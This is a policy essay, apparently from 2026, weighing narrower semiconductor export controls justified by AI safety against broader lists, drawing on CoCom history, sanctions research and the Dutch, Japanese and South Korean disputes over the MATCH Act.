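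Missiles, drones and military radios also rely on mature chips, and investigators have found ordinary commercial chips in Russian weapons fired at Ukraine. A government may have good reason to refuse equipment to a factory that supplies an army. Restricting a whole country's production is less promising, because weapons need so few chips. If 10,000 missiles each used 100 chips of 50 square millimetres, they would need about 800 wafers, which a large factory can process in a day.

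A government could restrict mature chips for any of these reasons, and all of them would be just as strong if AI stopped improving.

### Mature parts inside AI hardware

The best argument for including mature chips in a safety policy is that accelerators depend on them. In many accelerators, the processor and memory sit on a silicon interposer, a thin slab that carries the wiring between them. TSMC makes interposers with processes of about 65 nanometres. The wires are far enough apart for a dry DUV machine to print them in one exposure.

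Accelerators also need chips that control their power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at roughly 0.8 volts, or about 875 amps. If each power chip can handle 50 amps, the accelerator needs 18 of them. Servers contain many other mature chips, such as those that run the fans and keep time.

Restricting these parts would not be a useful way to limit accelerator production, even though accelerators cannot work without them. Suppose Huawei wanted 800,000 accelerators a year, each with 2,500 square millimetres of interposer, and got 16 usable interposers from each 300-millimetre wafer. It would need 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month. That is less than 1% of the capacity of SMIC alone, which could process the equivalent of roughly 450,000 such wafers a month in late 2025, most of them for mature chips.

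The power chips would be even harder to make scarce. Huawei would need 14.4 million of them, while Nexperia alone ships more than 110 billion components a year. A restriction would have to stop almost all of China's mature production before it limited the number of accelerators, and carmakers would run out of chips long before Huawei did. Such a restriction therefore fails on effect, separability and proportionality.

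Inspecting advanced packaging would work better, because far fewer factories package accelerators than make mature chips. Inspectors could count the finished accelerators at the packaging line, and a government could refuse specialised packaging equipment to factories that did not allow inspections. Officials would not need to know where the power chips came from.

Another version of the argument relies on the fact that SMIC sells mostly mature chips and uses the income to help pay for its advanced production. But SMIC spent about $7.3 billion on factories and equipment in 2024, almost as much as its revenue of $8 billion, so it already relied heavily on investors, loans and the state. Huawei spent roughly $25 billion on research and development that year, three times SMIC's revenue. The Chinese government and Huawei could probably replace much of SMIC's lost income if they considered AI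 chips important enough. The objection to singling out YMTC's storage revenue applies here too.

Skills and equipment are a more convincing link between mature and advanced chips, because engineers trained on a 28-nanometre line can move to a 7-nanometre one, and so can some of the machines. This supports inspecting factories that could be converted, as proposed for immersion lithography, but not restricting a factory whose machines cannot make advanced chips.

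Proponents of the strict view might worry that developers will eventually train dangerous models on mature chips. Nvidia's M40, a 28-nanometre accelerator from 2015, performs about 7 trillion operations a second. If each ran at 40% of that speed, a developer would need 4.1 million of them, drawing about a gigawatt, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A modern 28-nanometre design could do several times better. If the compute needed for the same capability fell tenfold a year, about 41,000 M40s drawing 10 megawatts would be enough after two years.

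But by then, 290 H100s could do the same job, and the world already has millions of accelerators at least that fast, which would be a much more urgent danger than new 28-nanometre chips. Even the MIRI team's draft treaty does not count chips made on processes older than 28 nanometres as advanced. A limit on the total computing power of unsupervised clusters would also cover a large cluster of older chips, without restricting the factories that make chips for cars.

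## What Cold War controls and coalition theory say about narrow lists

Dropping mature chips, ordinary memory and the country-wide ban on immersion machines would spare allied companies many lost sales. People who favour a short list often expect allies to enforce it more faithfully in return. The best historical test of that expectation is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, Japan and most of NATO agreed from 1949 to 1994 on goods to keep from communist states. CoCom had no treaty, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

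### Strategic embargo and economic warfare

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* distinguishes two policies that competed inside the committee. Under a strategic embargo, governments withhold only goods that add directly to the enemy's military strength. Under economic warfare, they withhold almost anything that helps the enemy's economy grow, because a richer economy can pay for a larger army. Mastanduno found that the allies backed a strategic embargo and resisted economic warfare, except for a few years around the Korean War.

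CoCom began with three lists: goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, goods they would sell only in limited quantities, and goods whose sales they would only report. Western European governments at first refused to ban many industrial goods that Washington wanted banned. They gave way after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and for about three years the lists were broad enough to amount to economic warfare.

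In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress also told the president to stop aid to any country that knowingly sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents could make exceptions for most goods, and no president ever cut off an ally. But Western Europe depended on American aid at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of its cooperation was voluntary.

The Korean armistice of July 1953 weakened the case for broad lists. In February 1954 Winston Churchill called for much freer trade with the Soviet bloc, and in August the committee cut its lists by nearly half. In 1958 it cut the embargo list again, to about 120 items, and abolished the list of goods under quantity limits.

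China faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union. According to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, CoCom extended its controls to China in 1950, and by December the United States had imposed its own complete embargo. Even before that, the American diplomat Troy Perkins worried about the strain on Britain, which held Hong Kong, and on France, which was fighting in Vietnam. From 1952 a sister committee, ChinCom, banned sales to China of about 200 kinds of goods that members could sell to the Soviet Union. British officials objected that China could get many of these goods through Moscow, so the extra list cost British exporters money and denied China little.

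In May 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying the extra restrictions on trade with China. Most other members, including Japan, soon followed, while the United States kept up an almost total embargo until 1971. Britain stayed in CoCom and continued to apply the shorter Soviet list to both China and the Soviet Union. An ally can evidently reject some restrictions while still applying others, so an overlong list does not necessarily end cooperation on its core items.

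Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after its members had settled on a narrow embargo. This is the strongest historical evidence for a short list. But in those years American officials also began mostly deferring to the allies on what to control and negotiating with them over enforcement. The shorter list may have worked partly because Washington had stopped trying to lengthen it. Cain's *Economic Statecraft during the Cold War* puts more emphasis on the embargo's harm to relations with Europe, especially Britain. That is compatible with Mastanduno's finding, since Britain objected most to restrictions on ordinary trade.

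### How the list grew again

In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the United States should worry less about finished products and more about the knowledge needed to design and make them. The Bucy report could have led to a shorter list, with many products released and only the know-how behind them guarded. Instead, the Defense Department listed critical technologies in 15 broad fields, and American officials pressed the allies to adopt wider controls too. Controls on know-how were harder to confine because the same know-how serves civilian and military products. Present controls have followed a similar path from chips to the tools for making them.

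Political incidents also lengthened the list. Western companies had helped to equip the Kama River truck plant, and Soviet units used some of the plant's trucks to invade Afghanistan in 1979. American politicians who had accepted the sales as civilian trade were outraged. A government that removed mature-chip tools from its list today would face similar anger if a chip made with them turned up in a missile, even though the safety argument for removing the tools would be unchanged.

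While some officials were adding items to CoCom's list, others were letting members sell items already on it. Members could request an exception if they could show that an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom granted thousands of exceptions a year, so the published list was a poor guide to what members were withholding. Under one exception, the American company Bryant Grinder sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

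The worst quarrel was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and extended them to European companies supplying the project. The French foreign minister accused the United States of declaring "what amounts to economic warfare on her allies". European governments told their companies to ignore the order, and President Reagan withdrew it in November 1982. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union.

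The pipeline dispute fits Mastanduno's distinction well, because the allies were defending a large civilian project, but the Toshiba-Kongsberg case fits it badly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The equipment belonged on even the shortest strategic list, and Japan and Norway both relied on the United States for protection against those submarines.

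Toshiba had refused Soviet requests until it learned that French companies were selling similar machines, which the French government defended as only "slightly above" the limits. The affair became public in 1987, several years after the first deliveries.

CoCom made its last big cut in June 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. Members immediately removed 30 of 116 categories and agreed to replace the rest with a much shorter "core list" of the most sensitive technologies. The shorter list did not keep the committee together for long. Members no longer had a common enemy, and they closed CoCom in March 1994.

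### Why coalitions fail after they agree

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly through economic sanctions, in which governments restrict trade to make another state change its behaviour. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. Governments first bargain over what each will do, then enforce the agreement. Shortening a list helps with bargaining because there is less to argue about, but its effect on enforcement is less certain.

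Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines how a leading state gets others to join its sanctions. In Diebold's summary, Martin tested her ideas on 99 cases since 1945 and found that a leader's commitment is most credible when the leader bears heavy costs itself and works through an international institution. A leader that gives up its own sales shows that it is unlikely to drop the policy and leave its partners exposed. An institution gives members more reason to keep to the sanctions, because a member that breaks its word may lose the institution's other benefits too.

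The United States failed the first of these tests during the pipeline dispute, when it was selling wheat to the Soviet Union while asking Europeans to break their pipeline contracts. The British were furious about the double standard. A shorter list would not have removed that grievance. American officials who license H200 sales to China for a 25% fee invite the same complaint when they ask allies to give up revenue.

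Earlier studies had found that sanctions by many countries were no more successful than sanctions by one country, and sometimes less, even though more participants should make sanctions hurt more. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) tested several explanations on sanctions from 1914 to 1990 and concluded that coalitions usually fail at enforcement, mainly because governments go back on their promises.

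The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union in 1980 shows how a coalition can fall apart after one member leaves. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, the other main exporters promised not to take advantage of it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. Reagan ended the embargo in 1981. Each country had joined partly because the others had, so one departure made the next more likely, and a target that expects this has good reason to wait.

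Drezner found that an international organisation can stop the process by reassuring members about one another, compensating those that waver and giving leaders an excuse to resist exporters at home. His regression gives a score for how much the target conceded. By his coefficients, a coalition with the highest level of cooperation but no organisation scores about 1.8 points lower than a country acting alone, while one with an organisation scores about 0.5 points higher. The units have no everyday meaning, but the loss without an organisation is clearly larger than the gain with one. Only ten of the 110 episodes had the highest level of cooperation, so neither estimate is very secure.

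Drezner measured concessions, whereas CoCom was meant to deny the Soviet Union technology whether or not it conceded anything. In his data, the most cooperative coalitions cost their targets 3.3% of national income without an organisation and 3.7% with one, so an improvised coalition can do real damage while it lasts. But a safety policy that offers licences in return for inspections needs concessions as well as delay, and China would have less reason to admit inspectors if it expected the coalition to collapse.

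### Easy agreement and real effect

A coalition can also hold together because it asks very little of its members. Some scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. They blamed most violations on vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity, and recommended help and discussion over penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties they chose are easy to keep.

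"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, for example, froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any more. Compliance with such a promise is little evidence that the parties would keep a harder one.

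Downs and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and consider cutting them together. The larger the agreed cut, the more a country gains by cheating. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5% cut. No threat, not even ending the agreement for good, can support a cut of more than about 37%.

The depth of an export control list depends on the sales it prevents members from making. Removing an item that allies already sell does not change the list's depth, but removing one that they withhold only because of the agreement makes it shallower. Keeping an item that nobody wanted to sell is reassuring but has no effect on the rival. A government should therefore judge a narrow list by the exports it prevents rather than by members' rate of compliance, which can rise simply because the rules have become easier.

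Another of their cases suggests a way to get both compliance and depth. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were often many times the legal limit. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water, which took up cargo space and cost owners money. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain ships without them, which cost owners about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule demanded more of shipowners but was much easier to check. This favours controls on items that inspectors can count, such as EUV machines and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, over rules that depend on guessing what a buyer will do.

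### When a shorter list changes an ally's choice

Suppose an allied government is deciding whether to join a set of controls. Its companies are the only suppliers of three groups of goods to a rival state, and it puts a dollar value on the security it gains by withholding each group. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Goods | Profit lost by refusing to sell | Security gained | Net gain |
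|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools | 300 | 500 | +200 |
| Tools for both old and new chips | 900 | 200 | −700 |
| Mature-chip tools | 600 | 50 | −550 |
| Whole list | 1,800 | 750 | −1,050 |

If the ally must accept or reject a list as a whole, it rejects the full list but accepts one that covers only advanced tools. Removing only the mature-chip tools from the full list does not change its decision, because the other two groups together still leave it with a net loss of 500. These results can change under different circumstances.

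| Circumstance | Net gain from the whole list | Net gain from advanced tools only | Does the shorter list change its choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | −1,050 | +200 | Yes |
| The leader offers aid worth 1,200 for joining either list | +150 | +1,400 | No, it joins either way |
| The rival punishes anyone who joins, at a cost of 250 | −1,300 | −50 | No, it stays out either way |
| The ally sees only a fifth of the security benefit | −1,650 | −200 | No, it stays out either way |

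American aid could have had the effect in the second row during the early 1950s, when allies accepted lists they disliked. The third row matters more now. If a rival retaliates against any cooperation, a shorter list reduces the lost sales but not the retaliation. The last row describes an ally that does not believe in the danger, and shortening the list will not persuade it.

An ally may also accept the whole list in public, withhold the advanced tools and quietly license everything else. It then gets the net gain of 200 without a dispute. If the leader responds by removing the other two groups from the list, the ally moves from partial to full compliance on paper, but its companies ship what they shipped before. A short list is supposed to prevent this kind of hollow coalition, but here shortening it only makes the official policy match what the ally already does. The shorter list could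 still help indirectly if officials used the time they saved on unimportant licences to check the important ones.

A second supplier makes even a good short list fragile. Suppose companies in two allied countries make equally good advanced tools, and the rival's orders are worth 300 in total. If both countries refuse to sell, each gains security worth 500. If both sell, each earns 150. If only one sells, it earns 300 and the other gets neither sales nor security, because the rival still gets the tools.

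Each country prefers to refuse as long as it trusts the other, since 500 is more than 300. If *p* is the chance that the other country refuses, refusing is better when:

500*p* > 300*p* + 150(1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be above 43%. If each country values the security at only 320, it needs to be 88% sure that the other will cooperate. Toshiba seems to have lost this kind of trust when it changed its mind after the French sales. Regular meetings and shared licence records could restore trust without penalties.

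If the security is worth only 250 to each country, trust is not enough. Both would still do better by refusing together than by selling together, but each could gain 50 by selling while the other refused. A penalty would have to be worth more than 50 to prevent this, or more than 200 if officials caught only one sale in four. The list contains the same single group of goods in all three versions. Only the value members place on its purpose differs, and shortening the list would not increase that value.

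### What CoCom had and a new coalition would lack

CoCom's members faced a common military threat. Most belonged to NATO, Japan had its own alliance with the United States, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them that war was possible. They also gave up little trade, because the Warsaw Pact countries never accounted for more than about 10% of it. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* adds that the Soviet Union and China did not seek open trade with the West, so their own policies helped limit that trade. China is now one of the allies' largest customers and can withhold minerals they need.

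Even under those conditions, the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of foreign technology. By the early 1980s about 1,000 Soviet intelligence officers were collecting it. The Pentagon estimated that their efforts had helped cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The official who ran the Pentagon's export controls had earlier estimated that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to a lead of about two to five years. Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls, because Soviet factories were also bad at using the technology they acquired. Chinese companies are much better at it, so the same amount of smuggling would shorten a delay more.

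A narrow list can make evasion easier to detect, since inspectors have fewer items to follow. But it also concentrates the rival's efforts on goods it badly wants, and each successful purchase matters more. A handful of immersion machines could be enough, according to the earlier estimate.

Drezner's results seem to support creating a formal organisation to replace CoCom, and the export-control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed one. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, arguing that it would force allies to choose publicly between the United States and China, that some might refuse, and that Washington would be tempted to use it for broader aims, such as punishing human rights abuses. Their objection is persuasive against an anti-China organisation with a growing list, but weaker against one whose rules apply to every buyer, as the rules of the supplier groups for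 nuclear and missile goods do in principle.

Export controls that target no particular country are not necessarily enforced. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is neutral in this way and has 42 members, including Russia. They share a control list and exchange information, but each government decides for itself what to export. A safety organisation would need a stronger commitment, such as shared inspections and an agreed response when a buyer refuses them. Its members would accept that only if they feared catastrophic AI enough to give up sales, and that danger is harder to agree on than the Soviet military threat was for CoCom's members.

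## The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea: what a narrower list would change

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have all accepted some limits on what their companies sell to China. Their officials have defended those limits by citing military risk and national security, so a coalition built on catastrophic AI risk would need them to adopt a reason they have not yet given. Their conduct since 2023 gives some idea of which restrictions they would keep without pressure from Washington.

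### What each government has accepted

In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chipmaking tools, which they did not publish. On 8 March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the government would require export licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines. She named neither China nor ASML. She gave three aims for Dutch export controls: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons of mass destruction, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The third aim is competitive. The first could cover an AI system that helps someone design a pathogen, though she did not make that argument.

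The licence requirement took effect that September. A year later the government extended it to two older immersion models that the United States already regulated on its own, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). ASML expected no effect on its earnings, because the change mostly moved licensing decisions from Washington to The Hague. Reinette Klever, then trade minister, said she had acted "for our safety", by which she meant security, since the Dutch word *veiligheid* covers both. In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment.

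Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and cover 23 categories of equipment, 11 of them for depositing thin films. The others are for lithography, etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but 42 countries and regions qualify for a simpler procedure. China does not, so each sale there needs its own licence. The economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan was not aiming at any particular country and wanted to prevent military use of the technology.

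Japan has been more reluctant to go further. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Tokyo tightened its limits on sales and servicing, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

South Korea has been the most cautious of the three. It has not announced a package of equipment controls like the Dutch and Japanese ones, and its memory makers stopped selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese companies because the American foreign direct product rule covers their products. When China was considering a ban on chips from the American company Micron in 2023, US officials asked the South Korean government to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over the lost sales, but it left that decision to the companies.

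All three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. China signed it too, and South Korea hosted the next international summit on AI safety. The three allies therefore already accept that the risk exists, but they have treated it as a matter for research and testing and have left export controls to their security officials.

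### The Dutch case against the MATCH Act

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act mainly because the United States would impose its own rules on allied companies whose governments did not adopt matching ones in time. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a record of parliamentary questions and answers, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma wrote in May that each country is responsible for its own export law. He added that the Netherlands shares its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, and he described the Dutch approach as "surgical" and aimed at non-proliferation and preventing undesirable end uses.

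He also gave a legal reason. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, Dutch controls apply to all countries on the same terms, and officials judge every application on its merits. A presumption that they will refuse every sale to China does not fit that system, but a rule that lets any factory qualify by admitting inspectors would fit much better. The answers do not mention AI.

The allies have the legal power to control goods that are not on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. The Dutch licence requirement of 2023 was a national measure, and Sjoerdsma referred to national measures as well as multilateral ones. This record contradicts CSIS, which writes that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can control goods outside the list.

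At first the Dutch government hoped that joining Pax Silica in June would convince Congress that no further limits on ASML were necessary, as Darroch (2026) explains in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*. Pax Silica is an American initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and rely less on Chinese technology. Japan and South Korea are also members. The Netherlands had previously been a "non-signing partner", according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win*. The same month Sjoerdsma met lawmakers and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to object to a bill that would set up "mechanisms to coerce allied countries", as Sterling and Alper put it in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

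In November Sjoerdsma said that talks with the United States were going well. Then the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive revived support for the bill in Washington, and Dutch statements became much sharper. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported on 18 November that a foreign ministry spokesperson had called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

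The prime minister, Rob Jetten, took the dispute to other European leaders. Beside President Macron in Paris on 2 December, he called the restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress at about the same time, and Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that the cabinet decided to send its own letter. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), members of parliament argued that the bill could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect. It is natural that they responded on strategic grounds, since the bill's sponsors have given them a strategic argument but no safety argument to answer.

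The European Commission supports the Dutch. Sjoerdsma said on 30 November that he felt backed by large EU countries and by the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). IO+ reports that Šefčovič has said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another. His power is limited, because EU member states license exports themselves and the Commission has no enforcement agency like the US Bureau of Industry and Security. CSIS warns that this leaves the Netherlands to face Chinese retaliation largely alone.

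As of 8 December 2026 the bill was still attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress wants to pass by the end of the year. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week, and Senator Ruben Gallego's doubts had raised Dutch hopes of a delay. Senator Jim Banks opposed a delay. In IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), he cites a survey in which 64% of Americans wanted chip trade policy to prioritise denying China a military advantage in AI. If Congress leaves the bill out of the defence bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. Gallego expects enough support for further restrictions even then.

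### Countermeasures from Brussels and Beijing

European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign rules that reach into Europe, as Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June, though he would not speculate about using any of them. One obvious candidate is the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. The EU could add the MATCH Act to the laws the statute covers. The other is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on public contracts and investment.

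The blocking statute would be a weak defence for ASML. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran despite the statute, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one. ASML depends on the United States even more directly, since its subsidiary Cymer, in California, makes light sources for its machines, and an order from Brussels to keep selling to China would not replace those parts.

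Sjoerdsma's June answers describe a Chinese decree that authorises countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach, including a list of foreign organisations and people who help to carry out those laws. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could break American law by servicing a machine in Shanghai, or be put on China's list for refusing. A Dutch licence rule would not be extraterritorial, so it would fall outside the decree's stated purpose. That would give only partial protection, since China banned Nexperia's exports after the Dutch government acted under a Dutch law.

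### What the restrictions cost

ASML has the most to lose, but it does not publish its sales to China by type of machine, so any breakdown is an estimate. CSIS puts China at 27% of the company's 2025 revenue. The member of parliament whose questions Sjoerdsma answered in May gave 33%. Both figures may be right if the 33% is a share of machine sales only. ASML's revenue that year was about €32.7 billion, including €24.5 billion from machines. On that reading, its sales to China were €8.8 billion, of which €8.1 billion was for machines and €0.7 billion, or about 8%, was for servicing and upgrades.

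China's share of ASML's sales is falling, and ASML expects it to be about 20% in 2026, Quell reports. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the sales at risk as up to $9 billion, which would be 20% of total sales of $45 billion. A total near $45 billion is plausible, since ASML sold €11.7 billion of goods and services in the third quarter alone.

The table divides the $9 billion. Its estimate for immersion machines is based on the roughly 90 that Chinese buyers acquired in 2024. At the American Enterprise Institute's prices of $55 million to $80 million each, these would have cost $5 billion to $7.2 billion, or 41 to 60% of ASML's revenue from China that year.

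| Product | Share of ASML's China revenue | Estimated value in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | None | $0 | ASML has never shipped one to China |
| Immersion DUV machines | 41–60% | $3.7–5.4 billion | Estimate from 2024 purchases |
| Servicing and upgrades | 5–15% | $0.5–1.4 billion | Assumed range around the 8% above |
| Dry DUV and other equipment | 25–54% | $2.3–4.9 billion | What remains |

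The immersion share may be too high, because Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2024, but a JP Morgan forecast gives the estimate some support. Darroch reports that the bank cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected the MATCH Act to end sales of the less advanced tools to China. That 10% is half of China's present share of ASML's revenue, which is about what immersion machines contribute in this estimate.

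The losses in the table do not subtract what ASML could earn by selling the refused machines elsewhere. It could probably sell some of them, given the strong demand from AI data centres. The table also leaves out the cost of the EUV ban. If Chinese companies would otherwise buy ten EUV machines a year at $150 million to $400 million each, the ban costs ASML $1.5 billion to $4 billion a year in sales it never made. Governments find this loss easier to accept because no existing contract or job disappears.

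Japan is exposed across more kinds of equipment. Tokyo Electron earned roughly 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, or about ¥1 trillion. It sells mostly deposition, etching, coating and cleaning tools, which both old and new factories use. A rule that removed a tenth of its Chinese business would cost it about ¥100 billion in revenue, or nearly $700 million. Japan therefore gained a good deal when the House committee dropped the country-wide limits on cryogenic etching, a technology that Tokyo Electron has been developing for storage chips. Nikon has less to lose on immersion machines, since ASML ships about 90% of them.

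Of the restrictions that affect South Korea, the one on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has the best safety case and costs the least. Huawei's target of 800,000 accelerators a year would need about 4.8 million HBM stacks. At an assumed $300 to $500 each, Samsung and SK Hynix are giving up $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion of sales, and in the present shortage they can sell the same stacks to American customers. The rules on equipment for their factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian matter more to them, because they have invested in those factories for many years.

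### Three regimes compared

The middle column below follows the House committee's version of the MATCH Act. The last column lists the restrictions that met the safety conditions in earlier sections.

| | Present regime | MATCH Act | Safety-limited regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Refused to China | Presumption of denial | Refused until China accepts inspection |
| Immersion DUV | Most accurate models refused; others depend on the buyer | Presumption of denial for all of China | Sold to factories that admit inspectors |
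| Servicing at advanced factories | Dutch and Japanese companies mostly continue | Licence required | Continues if the owner admits inspectors |
| HBM | Newer stacks refused to Chinese-owned companies | No major change | Sold to buyers who account for every stack |
| Korean memory factories in China | Annual licences, without upgrades | Existing factories exempt from country-wide controls | Upgrades allowed, with checks for stacking equipment |
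| Who issues the licences | Each government, under American pressure | The United States, if an ally does not match its rules | Each government, on shared criteria |
| ASML's yearly loss compared with today | None | About $4–7 billion | From almost nothing to about $6 billion |

The range in the last cell is wide because ASML's loss depends on how Chinese factories respond. Suppose immersion sales to China are worth $4.5 billion a year. If factories that buy a tenth of the machines refuse inspection, ASML loses $450 million a year. If factories that buy half of them refuse, it loses $2.25 billion. If Beijing forbids all Chinese factories to admit foreign inspectors, the safety-limited regime stops all of these sales and much of the servicing, and costs ASML nearly as much as the MATCH Act would.

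A ban on inspections by China is quite possible, given how Chinese officials reacted to the idea of tracking Nvidia's chips. The Dutch government would then have to choose between losing sales to China and quietly dropping the inspections. Much of the case for a narrower list depends on which it would choose.

### Why a narrower list might hold

If enough factories cooperated, the Netherlands could keep most of ASML's Chinese revenue and still restrict the factories that matter most. China also has a strong reason to cooperate, because it would gain from a reliable supply of foreign lithography machines. CSIS estimates that domestic machines meet only about 1% of its needs. Since December 2025 the Chinese government has required factories to buy at least half of their equipment domestically, but it has given Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines.

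That requirement also weakens ASML's argument that restrictions speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, which its finance chief, Roger Dassen, repeated in October, according to Stanciuc. China is already pushing its toolmakers to build substitutes regardless of what the allies do. ASML may lose a large part of the Chinese market over the next decade under any of the three regimes, so the Dutch government has more leverage to ask for inspections now than it will later.

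A safety rule would also fit how the Dutch and Japanese governments already explain their controls, which both describe as country-neutral and concerned with dangerous uses. Neither would have to tell its voters, or Beijing, that it was helping the United States stay ahead. Any buyer could read in the published terms what it had to do to get a licence, and an ally could point to those terms when China complained.

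South Korea would have the easiest choice of the three. It would keep a restriction on HBM that costs its companies little, and those companies would be free to upgrade their factories in China. The South Korean government might still hesitate to endorse a rule that it can now blame on the United States.

The narrower list would also relieve some of the pressure on the alliance. The Dutch and American governments disagree about older machines, servicing and American authority over Dutch companies. Dutch ministers have not asked to sell EUV machines to China or to abolish their own controls. The safety argument supports licences with conditions for older machines and servicing, and it gives no reason to prefer an American licence to a Dutch one. Disputes over these points have taken up meetings that the two governments could have used to discuss chip smuggling or factory inspections.

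### Why it might not

The Netherlands and Japan, however, adopted their present controls after months of American pressure, and both depend on the United States for their defence. The Dutch extended their rules in 2024 after the United States had regulated the same machines. If pressure explains most of what the allies have done, the United States would get fewer restrictions by asking for fewer, and might also lose those that pass the safety test.

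The United States could still use threats under a shorter list, reserving them for EUV machines and advanced factories. But the safety-limited regime would need skilled negotiators, because officials from several countries would have to agree on what inspectors may see, which chip samples they may take and what counts as a refusal. CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of its experienced staff and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments. A weakened agency might prefer a blanket ban partly because such a ban requires much less negotiating expertise.

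American chip sales also undermine a safety appeal. Under the January 2026 rule, China could buy 500,000 H200s if American customers had bought a million. By the earlier estimate, an immersion machine that printed only AI chips could support 460,000 Huawei accelerators a year, equal in raw computing power to about 370,000 H100s. The H200 allowance would give China about a third more computing power than that, without the wait for a factory to print the chips. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, but the rule still allows case-by-case approval. A ChinaTalk reader made a similar point about the MATCH Act, noting in a comment that Washington spent a year arguing over whether to sell H20s and H200s at all.

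Europe may also want Chinese AI developers to do well. European companies can download open-weight models from DeepSeek or Zhipu and run them on their own servers when American models are too expensive. If the Netherlands helped to slow those developers, European customers would depend more on a few American companies. That is a real drawback, but someone worried about misuse would reply that malicious users want open weights too. The two sides would have to agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer should stop publishing the weights.

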